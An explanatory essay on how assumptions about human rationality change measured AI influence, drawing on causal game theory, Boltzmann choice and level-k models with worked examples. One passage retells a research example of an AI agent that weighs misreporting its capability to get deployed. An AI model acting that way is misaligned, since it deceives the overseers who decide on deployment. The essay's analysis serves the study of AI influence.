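# How the assumed model of human rationality changes measured AI influence

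## Influence, power over a person, and four models of how people choose

An AI system influences a person when it changes how likely that person is to choose one option over another, for example by giving advice or offering discounts. Estimating this effect without observing real people, such as before the system is in use, requires assuming a human model, which is a rule that turns a person's options, beliefs and goals into choice probabilities. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have several such models, which can give very different estimates for the same system.

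The same action by an AI adviser can have different influence depending on how the person chooses. For example, a saver on a website must pick plan A, worth $1,000 to them, or plan B, worth $900. The website earns a commission on B, so its AI adviser promises a $150 bonus to anyone who picks B, and pays it afterwards. One saver always takes the better deal and knows that the adviser pays. The promise moves this saver from never picking B to always picking it, so the adviser's influence is 1, the maximum. A second saver chooses noisily, so they are more likely to pick the better deal but don't always do so. With moderate noise, the promise raises the chance of B from 0.27 to 0.62, so the influence is 0.35. A third saver calculates as well as the first but gives little thought to the adviser, and assumes it is as likely to keep the money as to pay. The promise is worth $75 to this saver, which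 brings B to only $975, so the influence is 0.

### Influence, power and the baseline

Each of those scores is a difference between two probabilities. The idea goes back to *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to define power precisely enough to measure it. His intuition was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway. Dahl's measure is M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of B's response if A acts and p₂ the probability if A does not. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if the professor threatens to fail anyone who has not read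 it, M for the threat is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, M for the request is 0.

M is therefore specific to one means and one kind of response, so the professor has no single amount of power over the student in general. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the request makes him go swimming instead. Because M does not depend on intent, researchers can measure an AI system's effect without first settling what the system "wants".

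Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, but it helps to keep them apart. Call a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may face a policy. Influence is then the change in the probability of a person's choice x caused by one AI policy π, compared with a stated baseline policy π₀:

influence of π = P(x if the AI follows π) − P(x if the AI follows π₀)

An AI's power over a person is the largest influence it could have under any policy available to it. Dahl mentions in a footnote a rival definition by John French that also uses a maximum. It defines A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B minus the greatest resistance B can offer.

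In the savings adviser example, the results depend heavily on the baseline and the range of policies. The table scores the $150 bonus against two baselines, no bonus and an older policy of paying $120, then gives the adviser's power if it may promise and pay any amount up to $400.

| Saver | Influence of $150 bonus (baseline: no bonus) | Influence of $150 bonus (baseline: $120 bonus) | Power with bonuses up to $400 (baseline: no bonus) |
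|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better deal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chooses noisily | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Treats payment as a coin flip | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first saver already picked B for $120, so the new policy changes nothing against that baseline. The bottom row is more worrying because an audit of the adviser's current policy would find no influence, even though the adviser has complete power over this saver. A $150 promise does not change this saver's choice, but any promise above $200 does.

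Dahl defined M with ordinary conditional probabilities and deliberately avoided the question of causation. An adviser that showed its offer mainly to people who were about to buy B anyway would therefore get a high M without changing a single choice. For influence in the sense above, both probabilities must describe the same person, under policies that someone makes the AI follow. Usually nobody has observed at least one of the two, so it has to come from the human model.

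### Four human models

**Perfect maximisation.** A perfectly rational person always picks an option with the highest expected utility, given correctly updated beliefs. If a single option is best, its probability is 1 and every other option's is 0. Standard game theory assumes this of every player, and adds that the players are right about one another; the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by switching alone. (In causal models of games, a rationality relation does this job: it is the rule for which policies an agent may adopt given everything else in the game.)

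**Boltzmann choice.** A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option a with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected utility U(a):

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)), with the sum over all available options b

The rationality parameter β sets how closely a person's choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person becomes a perfect maximiser. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. With two options, only the difference in utility matters, and the formula simplifies to P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(U(B) − U(A)))). The noisy saver above has β = 1, with utility measured in hundreds of dollars. Without the bonus, B is one unit worse than A, so the probability of choosing B is 0.27. With the bonus, B is half a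 unit better, and the probability rises to 0.62.

Exponentials avoid two problems with making probabilities directly proportional to payoffs, which the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 ratio rule allows. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe both problems in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. The ratio rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes its predictions, though it should make no difference to the person.

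**Quantal response** is the economists' name for noisy choice in which better options are more likely to be chosen. Its logit form is the Boltzmann formula, usually with λ, the "precision", in place of β, so "logit quantal responder" and "Boltzmann-rational human" describe the same model.

The equilibrium version does add something. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a state in which all players choose noisily and all correctly expect the others' noise. Formally, as *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) sets it out, the formula must hold for every player at once, with each player's expected utilities calculated from the others' actual choice probabilities:

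pᵢ(a) = exp(λ·uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ·uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ))

where p₋ᵢ stands for the choice probabilities of everyone except player i. The probabilities appear on both sides, so one has to solve for them. A solution always exists, though there may be several.

Measuring influence as defined above often doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. If the analyst fixes the AI's policy and the person knows it, the person just responds noisily to that policy. Mutual expectations matter when the AI's policy responds to the person, or when several people react to each other.

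**Level-k reasoning.** Players in this model can choose the best action given their beliefs, but their beliefs about other players are crude. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) describes a version in which a level-0 player picks uniformly at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The saver who treated the bonus as a coin flip is a level-1 reasoner. A level-2 saver would assume that the adviser is level 1. Such an adviser expects savers to choose at random whatever it does, so it gains nothing by paying the bonus. The level-2 saver therefore expects no bonus, and no promise, however large, would work.

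Hybrid models include the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels, and quantal level-k, in which players reason in steps and choose noisily. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that level-k models often predict people's first moves in a game better than equilibrium does.

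Even in a small game with fixed payoffs, the probability that the models assign to one choice can range from 0 to 1. Goeree and colleagues discuss a game in which two players each decide whether to insist or give way. If exactly one insists, that player earns 6 and the other 2; otherwise both earn nothing. Perfect maximisers in the symmetric equilibrium give way a quarter of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 0.4, players give way about 40 per cent of the time, close to the 37 per cent in the experiment that Goeree and colleagues use for comparison. A level-1 player, who expects a coin-flipping opponent, earns 3 on average by insisting and 1 by giving way, so never gives way. A level-2 player, who expects the other to insist, always gives way.

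### Two arguments for the Boltzmann formula, and an oddity

The older argument starts from random shocks to utility. Each option's utility is increased by a shock s multiplied by 1/β, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The shocks may be slips, moods, or features of the options that the analyst cannot see. The person picks B over A whenever s(A) − s(B) is smaller than β·(U(B) − U(A)). If the shocks are independent and each follows the extreme-value distribution, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, which gives the two-option formula above. *Quantal Choice Analysis*, by the economist Daniel McFadden (1976), adds that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed shocks gives this formula.

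McFadden also points out that one person whose tastes vary from day to day is mathematically equivalent to a random draw from a population of perfect maximisers with different fixed tastes. The two interpretations imply very different influence on each person. If each saver's tastes vary, the $150 bonus changes every saver's chance of picking B by 0.35. If tastes are fixed but differ between savers, the bonus changes the choice of 35 savers in every 100 and has no effect on the other 65. Observing a single choice from each saver is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

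The other argument assumes that we know only the size of a person's average error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suppose that a person settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by a fixed amount ε. Many choice rules would produce that average. The Boltzmann formula is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing beyond the average, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. An ε of zero corresponds to infinite β, and the ε of someone who chooses at random corresponds to β = 0. Larger errors give a negative β, which describes someone who leans towards the worse options. With β = 1, the noisy saver without a bonus loses $27 on average, compared with $50 for someone who flips a coin.

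This derivation covers one decision at a time, but an influence score depends on two. With the bonus, B is better than A by only $50. A saver who keeps β = 1 now loses about $19 on average. For the average loss to stay at $27, the saver would have to pick the worse plan more than half the time, and the bonus would have an influence of 0.19 instead of 0.35. So the average-error argument alone doesn't justify using the same β for the baseline policy and the new one. The random-shock argument better supports using the same β, provided the AI's policy doesn't change the size of the shocks.

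Both arguments also concern noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic errors too: they are swayed by how a choice is framed, give too much weight to losses, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A model with random errors cannot reproduce these biases at any value of β.

The Boltzmann formula also handles duplicate options badly, because the odds it gives between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrated it with people who split evenly between a pony and a bicycle. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, we would expect half of them to still choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle, but the formula predicts a third for each option.

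*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people choosing paths across a small grid on a screen. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and 41 per cent did. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to options that resemble each other, predicted no change from 47.5 per cent. With only 37 people in the second group, the data could not rule out that prediction.

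When an AI system controls the menu, this oddity produces spurious influence. If the savings adviser drops the bonus and instead lists plan B three times under different names, the formula at β = 1 raises the chance of choosing some version of B from 0.27 to 0.52, an influence of 0.26 from relabelling alone. A perfect maximiser's choice would not change. The standard repair is the nested logit model, which groups similar options first and, in the limit, counts identical ones as a single option. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* uses it for similar dwellings in the same community.

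### The units of β

A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of utility are stated. The noisy saver had β = 1 per hundred dollars. An analyst who copies "β = 1" but enters the payoffs in dollars is in effect modelling a perfect maximiser, and the influence of the $150 bonus comes out at 1.00. With payoffs in thousands of dollars, it comes out at 0.04. Wright and Leyton-Brown explain that multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the predictions, although adding a constant does not, which is awkward because utility has no natural scale.

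If every payoff is multiplied by 100, dividing β by 100 keeps the predicted choices the same. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also reports a payoff-normalised value, the fitted parameter times the average gap between the best and worst option in each decision. For the saver, this value is 0.75 in any currency unit, averaging over the decisions with and without the bonus. But a normalised value is only reliable for the decisions it came from. Applying it to a decision with ten times the stakes assumes that people are no more careful when more money is at risk, whereas a fixed β per dollar implies that they are much more careful. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no reason in advance to expect a precision that predicts well in one experiment to do so in another with different people and payment.

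## Where the human model enters a causal calculation of influence

Suppose the savings website has been offering and paying a $250 bonus on plan B, and now plans to keep offering it but stop paying. An analyst could forecast the effect from how savers have responded to the offer so far. Noisy savers with β = 1 picked B 82 per cent of the time. They will see the same offer, so the forecast stays at 82 per cent, and the influence of the new policy relative to the old one is 0. The analyst could instead forecast what savers will do once they know the bonus is no longer paid. B is then $100 worse than A, so noisy savers pick it only 27 per cent of the time, and the influence is −0.55.

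The look-up treats the saver like any variable in a standard causal model, with a fixed table that gives the probability of each response for every combination of direct causes. Such models assume that intervening on one variable leaves the other variables' tables unchanged, which is reasonable for a barometer. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, argue that this assumption fails for strategic decision-makers, and that relabelling some variables as "decisions" does not fix it. A saver's responses depend on what the saver knows about the adviser, so changing the adviser can change the saver's table.

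*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to find cheese. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, a mouse with a fixed response table keeps going right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while a mouse that has learned of the move goes left and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. People usually adapt like the second mouse, but not to every change. The saver who treats payment as a coin flip would switch plans if A became worse, but behaves as before when the adviser stops paying.

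### The parts of a mechanised game

Hammond and colleagues build adaptation into the causal diagram itself and call the result a mechanised game. Here is how to construct one for the savings adviser.

The calculation starts with the variables that take a value each time someone uses the website. The adviser makes an offer, the saver sees it and chooses a plan, and the adviser sees the choice and pays or keeps the money. The offer, choice and payment are decision variables, and the saver's and adviser's payoffs are utility variables. An arrow into a decision shows what the person making it knows at the time, so the choice has an arrow from the offer but none from the payment.

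Each of these variables then gets a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first one behaves. A decision's mechanism is a decision-rule variable, whose value is a whole rule. For example, the saver's choice might be "B", while the saver's choice rule might be "B whenever the offer is above $100". The adviser's policy consists of an offer rule and a payment rule. The mechanisms of the other variables hold the parameters of the game, such as how much the saver values each plan.

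Arrows can also connect mechanisms. An arrow from the payment rule to the choice rule means that the saver considers the adviser's payment habits when deciding how to respond to offers. These arrows can form loops, because the adviser may also consider how savers choose when setting its payment rule.

For each decision, a rationality relation specifies which decision rules the agent may adopt, given the mechanisms with arrows into the decision rule. It is a relation rather than a function because rules can tie, as when a saver finds A and B equally good and may adopt either. A rational outcome is a set of rules, one for each decision, that satisfies all the relations. If each agent makes only one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

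The human model enters the calculation of an adviser's influence at one point, the saver's rationality relation. To calculate the influence of the adviser's policy, the analyst sets the adviser's two rules directly, which removes every arrow into them. The saver's rationality relation then produces a choice rule, which gives the probability of B. The analyst repeats this with the baseline policy and subtracts the baseline probability from the first. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the causal effect of an AI's policy in essentially this way, as a difference in the probability of an outcome.

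### Best response is one relation among many

Write m for all the mechanisms other than the saver's own choice rule, and r(m) for the set of choice rules that the relation permits. Three of the human models then look like this:

- Best response: r(m) contains every choice rule with the highest expected utility, given m.
- Boltzmann response: r(m) contains one rule, which applies the Boltzmann formula to the plans' expected utilities after each offer, given m.
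- Level-1 response: r(m) contains the best responses to m′, a copy of m in which random rules replace the adviser's real ones.

Hammond and colleagues use best response in their worked examples, but their framework does not require it. They remark that rationality relations can also describe boundedly rational agents, such as someone who settles for any rule within a margin ε of the best one. In a footnote, they add that a relation could make every agent choose at random, or even minimise expected utility, and that one can think of the relations "as defining the degree(s) of rationality in a game". The Boltzmann and level-1 relations above are not theirs, but both meet the formal requirement of permitting at least one rule for every m.

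Best response is still the usual model of the human. Liu and colleagues assume it for both the human and the AI. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a review by Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), notes long-standing doubts about whether people are rational but deliberately leaves that debate aside. Whether people are rational matters more for influence than for many other uses of these models, because the person's response is what is being measured.

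### Which arrows reach the saver's choice rule

In Hammond and colleagues' sense, a mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules that the rationality relation permits. If no such change is possible, whatever the payoffs, the arrow from the mechanism to the decision rule is removed.

For best response, they prove that the diagram alone is enough to run this test. An arrow remains if the mechanism could affect the person's payoff, given what the person sees and does, or could affect what the person sees. For other relations, they propose finding the probabilities that the relation takes as inputs, then checking which mechanisms can affect them.

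With an offer of $150, B is worth $1,050 to the saver if the adviser always pays and $900 if it never does. The saver's best response is B in the first case and A in the second, so the arrow from the adviser's payment rule to the saver's choice rule remains. It also remains for a Boltzmann saver with any β above 0, but at β = 0 choice is random and every arrow into the choice rule disappears. A level-1 saver values B at $975 whatever the real payment rule is, so the arrow disappears.

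The saver sees the offer before choosing, so knowing the adviser's offer rule adds nothing to what the saver knows about B. A Boltzmann saver therefore responds to a $150 offer in the same way whether the adviser makes it every day or once a year, and the arrow from the offer rule to the saver's choice rule disappears. Under best response the arrow remains, but only because a choice rule has the highest expected utility as long as it does well on the offers that the adviser actually makes. If the adviser never offers $150, any response to $150 is permissible, so a change in the offer rule can change which choice rules are permitted. A stricter relation, which demands a best response to every possible offer, removes the arrow here too. The arrow would reflect a substantive dependence if the adviser knew something about the plans that the saver did not, because the offer could then give the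 saver new information.

| Arrow into the saver's choice rule | Best response | Boltzmann response to the known policy (β > 0) | Level-1 response to an imagined adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the adviser's payment rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| From the adviser's offer rule | Yes, but only because of offers never made | No | No |
| From the saver's own payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the adviser's payoffs | No | No | No |

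The bottom row would change for a level-2 saver, who predicts what the adviser will do from the adviser's payoffs. That saver's rule depends on those payoffs, but still not on what the adviser actually does.

The offer still influences the saver in the level-1 column. Any promise above $200 persuades this saver, so raising the offer from $150 to $250 has an influence of 1. The effect runs through the arrow from the offer to the choice, and the saver's response table stays fixed. The missing arrow rules out only an effect of the adviser's payment habits.

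Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game, so a level-1 saver's false beliefs about the adviser have to be built into the relation. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, represent such beliefs explicitly. Each agent has its own diagram of the game, which may be wrong, and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams. At the lowest level, the other party has a fixed policy and counts as part of the environment. To solve the game, one computes the best response at the lowest level, puts that policy in place of the beliefs one level up, and repeats until the top level.

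In their example, an AI agent misunderstands the test that decides whether it is deployed. The AI is highly capable with probability 0.1. The human can see whether it is, and deploys it only if it reports its capability truthfully. The AI instead assumes that the human cannot see its capability and rejects anything that looks highly capable. Under that assumption, reporting low capability raises a highly capable AI's chance of deployment from 0 to 1, but in the real game it lowers the chance from 1 to 0, so the predicted influence has the largest possible size and the wrong sign.

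Such errors can be one-sided. In an example from *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), a level-1 agent assumes the other agent is level 0, but the other agent is level 2 and correctly identifies the first as level 1. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) also represents agents' mental models of one another in a graph, and its definition of equilibrium distinguishes an agent's optimal strategy from its actual behaviour.

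### From arrows to amounts

The causal diagram has an arrow from the adviser's payment rule to the saver whether the saver is maximising or noisy, but the same change in that rule can affect the two savers very differently. Suppose the offer is $150 and savers know how often the adviser pays. A maximising saver picks B once the payment rate exceeds two-thirds.

| Change in how often the adviser pays | Influence on a maximising saver | Influence on a noisy saver (β = 1) | Influence on a level-1 saver |
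|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 60 per cent | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| From 60 to 80 per cent | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| From 80 to 100 per cent | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The graph alone therefore does not determine the amount of influence, which also depends on the payoffs, the two policies and the relation, including the value of β if the person chooses noisily. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, explain that a missing arrow means one rule does not depend on the other under any payoffs or probabilities. An arrow means only that some payoffs and some pair of policies would make a difference. For example, if the adviser offers just $50, no payment rule will change the maximising saver's choice.

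Assuming best response also makes influence jump when behaviour changes only slightly. Liu and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, in which both players normally choose each move a third of the time. If one player becomes slightly less likely to play rock, the other's probability of playing paper drops from one-third to 0. A Boltzmann player would barely react. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and β = 1. If the first player's chance of rock falls by 2 percentage points and the other two moves gain 1 point each, the Boltzmann player plays paper 32 per cent of the time instead of 33.

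### Changes that the person can and cannot adapt to

The analyst's two forecasts about the unpaid bonus were both correct, but for different interventions. Hammond and colleagues call a change "pre-policy" if agents know of it before they settle on their rules. Such a change acts on a mechanism, and its effects spread along the arrows between mechanisms. A "post-policy" change comes after the agents have settled on their rules, which then stay the same even if they no longer make sense. The two kinds of change differ in what agents know when they settle on a rule, not in the order of moves.

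For the $250 offer, the probabilities of choosing B are:

| Saver | Adviser pays | Adviser stops paying, saver unaware | Adviser stops paying, saver knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Level-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

While savers are unaware, stopping payment has an influence of 0 in every row, whichever human model is used. Once they know, its influence ranges from −1 to 0, depending on the model. The level-1 saver keeps choosing B to get a bonus that is not paid.

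The length of an experiment can determine which of these effects it measures. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of repeated play, in which a change that stays in place every round lets the agent learn and adapt. If the change occurs in only one round, after learning has settled, the agent still follows its old rule. A one-week trial of the unpaid bonus would find no influence on savers who expect their money at the end of the year.

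Hammond and colleagues work through both kinds of change in a job-market game, where the party that may adapt is a firm's automated hiring system. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the system sees only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

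Suppose someone forces the worker to attend university and the firm does not know. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if the system's existing rule accepts graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Both rules are consistent with best response, because in one equilibrium nobody goes to university and the rule for graduates never affects payoffs. If the firm does know, its expected payoff is 0.5 from hiring a graduate and −0.5 from rejecting one, so the system hires the worker, whose expected payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues' own example of a known change is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. A degree then carries no information about temperament, so the system hires everyone and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

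In these examples, a change is either known to everyone who might adapt or hidden from them all. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory so that each change can be visible to some agents, who then have a chance to adapt to it, and hidden from others. In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, Alice and Bob each get one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. Someone then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both stay silent. Bob still confesses, but Alice now sees two equilibria. If she is equally likely to stay silent or confess, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. Alice's choice is the same whether the new reward is real or a lie. Similarly, an adviser's announcement can change what a saver does even if what the adviser pays stays the same.

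### When influence is a range

A single policy can have a range of possible influences if a relation permits several rules or a game has several rational outcomes. For example, suppose a saver accepts any rule that falls short of the best one by at most $60 on average. Without a bonus, B is worth $100 less than A, so the saver may choose B with any probability up to 0.6. With a $150 bonus for B, A is worth only $50 less than B, so the saver may choose B with any probability. The bonus could therefore change the probability of choosing B by anything from −0.6 to 1.

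Assuming that people best respond can also leave a range of possible values for influence. Liu and colleagues describe a household robot and a person who may work together or separately, and both arrangements are equilibria. Programming the robot to collaborate makes collaboration the person's best response. The influence of that programming is 0 if the two would have collaborated anyway and 1 if they would not. Liu and colleagues average over the outcomes, which requires a probability for each.

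The weights also matter in Hammond and colleagues' study of British home insurance. The regulator had proposed a ban on charging existing customers more than new ones. In the model, before the ban, the firms' pricing algorithms set renewal prices that leave customers who are willing to switch indifferent between staying and leaving. Depending on what those customers do, between 0 and 72 per cent of all customers switch. After the ban, either none or 43.2 per cent do. With equal weight on every outcome, the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points. Without weights, the effect could be anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.

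There is no such range when the person is modelled as Boltzmann-rational and the AI's policy is fixed and known, because the Boltzmann formula gives the person exactly one decision rule. The range can return if the AI's policy also responds to the person, because there may then be several quantal response equilibria.

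## Influence through rewards and penalties

Dahl's measure gives the change in a person's probability of complying, but not the costs involved. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that an adequate measure of power also needs the costs to both sides. He defined the cost of A's power over B as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its strength as what B loses by refusing. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing game theory to the study of social power.

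Suppose an AI dispatcher offers a courier a bonus for taking an inconvenient order, and the courier knows the dispatcher will pay it. Taking the order lowers the courier's utility by 1 unit, before counting the bonus. Refusing means losing the bonus, so the strength of the dispatcher's power equals the bonus. A perfectly rational courier accepts whenever this strength exceeds 1. Bonuses of 1.2 and 5 therefore have the same influence on this courier, but different strengths. If rain increases the loss from taking the order to 3, the courier accepts only with the larger bonus.

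### From a step to a curve

For a perfect maximiser, influence is a step. Any bonus below 1 does nothing, any bonus above 1 secures acceptance, and at exactly 1 the courier is indifferent. For a Boltzmann-rational courier, the two-option formula makes acceptance rise smoothly with the bonus t:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(t − 1)))

The formula turns Harsanyi's strength into Dahl's probability: what matters is strength minus the cost of complying, multiplied by β. At β = 2, the courier accepts 12 per cent of the time without a bonus, 40 per cent with a bonus of 0.8 and 60 per cent with 1.2. The influence of each bonus, compared with no bonus, is:

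| Bonus | Perfect maximiser | Noisy courier, β = 2 | Noisier courier, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

If the courier is noisy, an analyst who assumes perfect rationality understates the dispatcher's influence below the threshold and overstates it above. Some overstatement remains however large the bonus, because a noisy courier sometimes accepts without one. At β = 2 that happens 12 per cent of the time, so no bonus can have an influence above 0.88. At β = 0.5 the limit is 0.62.

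Reliable compliance also requires a much larger bonus than it would from a maximiser, who needs only slightly more than 1. For a 0.95 probability of compliance, the bonus must be t = 1 + ln(19)/β, which is about 2.5 at β = 2 and 6.9 at β = 0.5.

Small bonuses can be cost-effective. With 100 couriers and β = 2, a bonus of 0.8 costs the dispatcher 32 units and produces 28 extra acceptances, at about 1.14 units each. A bonus of 1.2 costs about 1.5 units per extra acceptance, and the bonus that secures 95 per cent acceptance costs about 2.8. Part of the money goes to couriers who would have accepted anyway. An analyst who assumed that couriers were maximisers would dismiss the 0.8 bonus as useless, even though it costs the least per extra acceptance of the three.

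A penalty for refusing has the same strength as a reward of equal size for accepting, so the Boltzmann formula gives the same acceptance rate for both. People who dread losses more than they value gains would respond more to the penalty. The dispatcher imposes the penalty only on couriers who refuse. With a penalty of 1.2, a maximising courier always accepts, so the dispatcher never has to carry out the threat. Among 100 noisy couriers with β = 2, however, about 40 refuse and suffer the penalty. Assuming perfect rationality therefore makes threats appear to require nothing further from the dispatcher and to do no harm to couriers who can calculate.

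### The effect of a little more money

To find what a small increase in the bonus does, differentiate the acceptance probability p with respect to t:

dp/dt = β·exp(−β(t − 1)) / (1 + exp(−β(t − 1)))² = β·p·(1 − p)

The second step works because 1 − p equals exp(−β(t − 1)) / (1 + exp(−β(t − 1))). The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one-half, meaning the person is undecided, so the marginal effect peaks there at β/4. At β = 2, adding 0.1 to the bonus raises acceptance by about 5 percentage points near the threshold, by 2 points starting from no bonus, and by less than 1 point once acceptance has reached 95 per cent. A dispatcher with a limited budget would do best to spend it on couriers who are close to indifferent.

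As people become more rational, the influence of a bonus on them can rise and then fall. The 0.8 bonus has an influence of 0.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.28 at β = 2. Its influence peaks at about 0.31 near β = 3, then falls to 0.12 at β = 10 and to 0 for a maximiser. A very noisy courier barely responds to the bonus, and a very precise one is rarely swayed because the bonus is too small to change which option is best. The 1.2 bonus is above the threshold, so its influence keeps rising with β.

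### When the AI adapts as well

These calculations hold the dispatcher's policy fixed. Harsanyi used a different, game-theoretic measure of strength for cases where both parties can pressure each other. An AI that adjusts its policy to what people do adds a related complication.

Suppose an AI auditor decides whether to check expense claims, and an employee decides whether to pad them. Padding earns the employee 1 if the auditor doesn't check and costs the employee a fine if it does. An honest claim earns 0. Checking costs the auditor 1, and failing to check a padded claim costs it 2. What happens if the company raises the fine from 1 to 4?

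In Nash equilibrium, the employee pads exactly as often as before. Whatever the fine is, the auditor is willing to mix checking and not checking only if the employee pads half the time. If padding became rarer, the auditor would stop checking, and padding would become profitable again. The auditor's behaviour changes instead, with 20 per cent of claims checked rather than 50 per cent.

Under quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noise on both sides, the higher fine does reduce padding. With β = 2 for both, padding falls from 50 to 28 per cent, and the auditor checks only 29 per cent of claims. If the auditor had kept checking half of all claims, padding would have fallen to 5 per cent. The auditor's adaptation therefore removes about half of the fine's effect on noisy employees, compared with all of it under Nash equilibrium.

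McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit form of their equilibrium approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. In the audit example, padding under the higher fine has risen back to 43 per cent at β = 10 and approaches 50 per cent as β increases further. Here too, the incentive works best on people whose choices are moderately noisy.

### The own-payoff effect in experiments

The audit is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player gains when the two choices match and the other gains when they differ. (Security games, in which a defender spreads patrols over several targets, are similar.) When changing a player's own payoffs shifts that player's choices, economists call the shift an own-payoff effect. Nash equilibrium predicts no such effect in two-option games of this kind, so these games are a good test of whether rewards influence people who are also anticipating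 someone else's choice.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, reanalysed several such experiments. In one set, groups of 12 students played repeatedly against randomly changing partners. The "row" player earned 10 cents for a match on down and right, and either 40 or 90 cents for a match on up and left. The "column" player earned 10 cents for any mismatch. Row players should choose up half the time in both versions. Averaged over sessions, they chose it 55 per cent of the time when it could earn 40 cents and 64 per cent when it could earn 90, an influence of 0.09. The 40-cent average is unreliable because it comes from only two sessions, with rates of 46 and 64 per cent. All six 90-cent sessions fell between 61 and 68 per cent.

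The effect is far larger when people play only once. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) pairs games in which behaviour matched the standard prediction with versions in which changed payoffs made the prediction fail. In the matching pennies game, each player earned 80 cents for a favourable outcome and 40 for an unfavourable one. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff for the top-left outcome, to 320 cents in one version and 44 in another.

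| Row's top-left payoff (cents) | Top: Nash equilibrium | Top: observed | Top: logit quantal response equilibrium, over all values of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 50–85% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 35–50% |

Compared with the symmetric game, the high payoff of 320 had an influence of 0.48 on choosing top, and the low payoff of 44 had an influence of −0.40. Nash equilibrium predicts 0 for both. Column players seem to have anticipated the change. They chose left 16 per cent of the time in the 320 game and 80 per cent in the 44 game, fairly close to the Nash predictions of 12.5 and 91 per cent.

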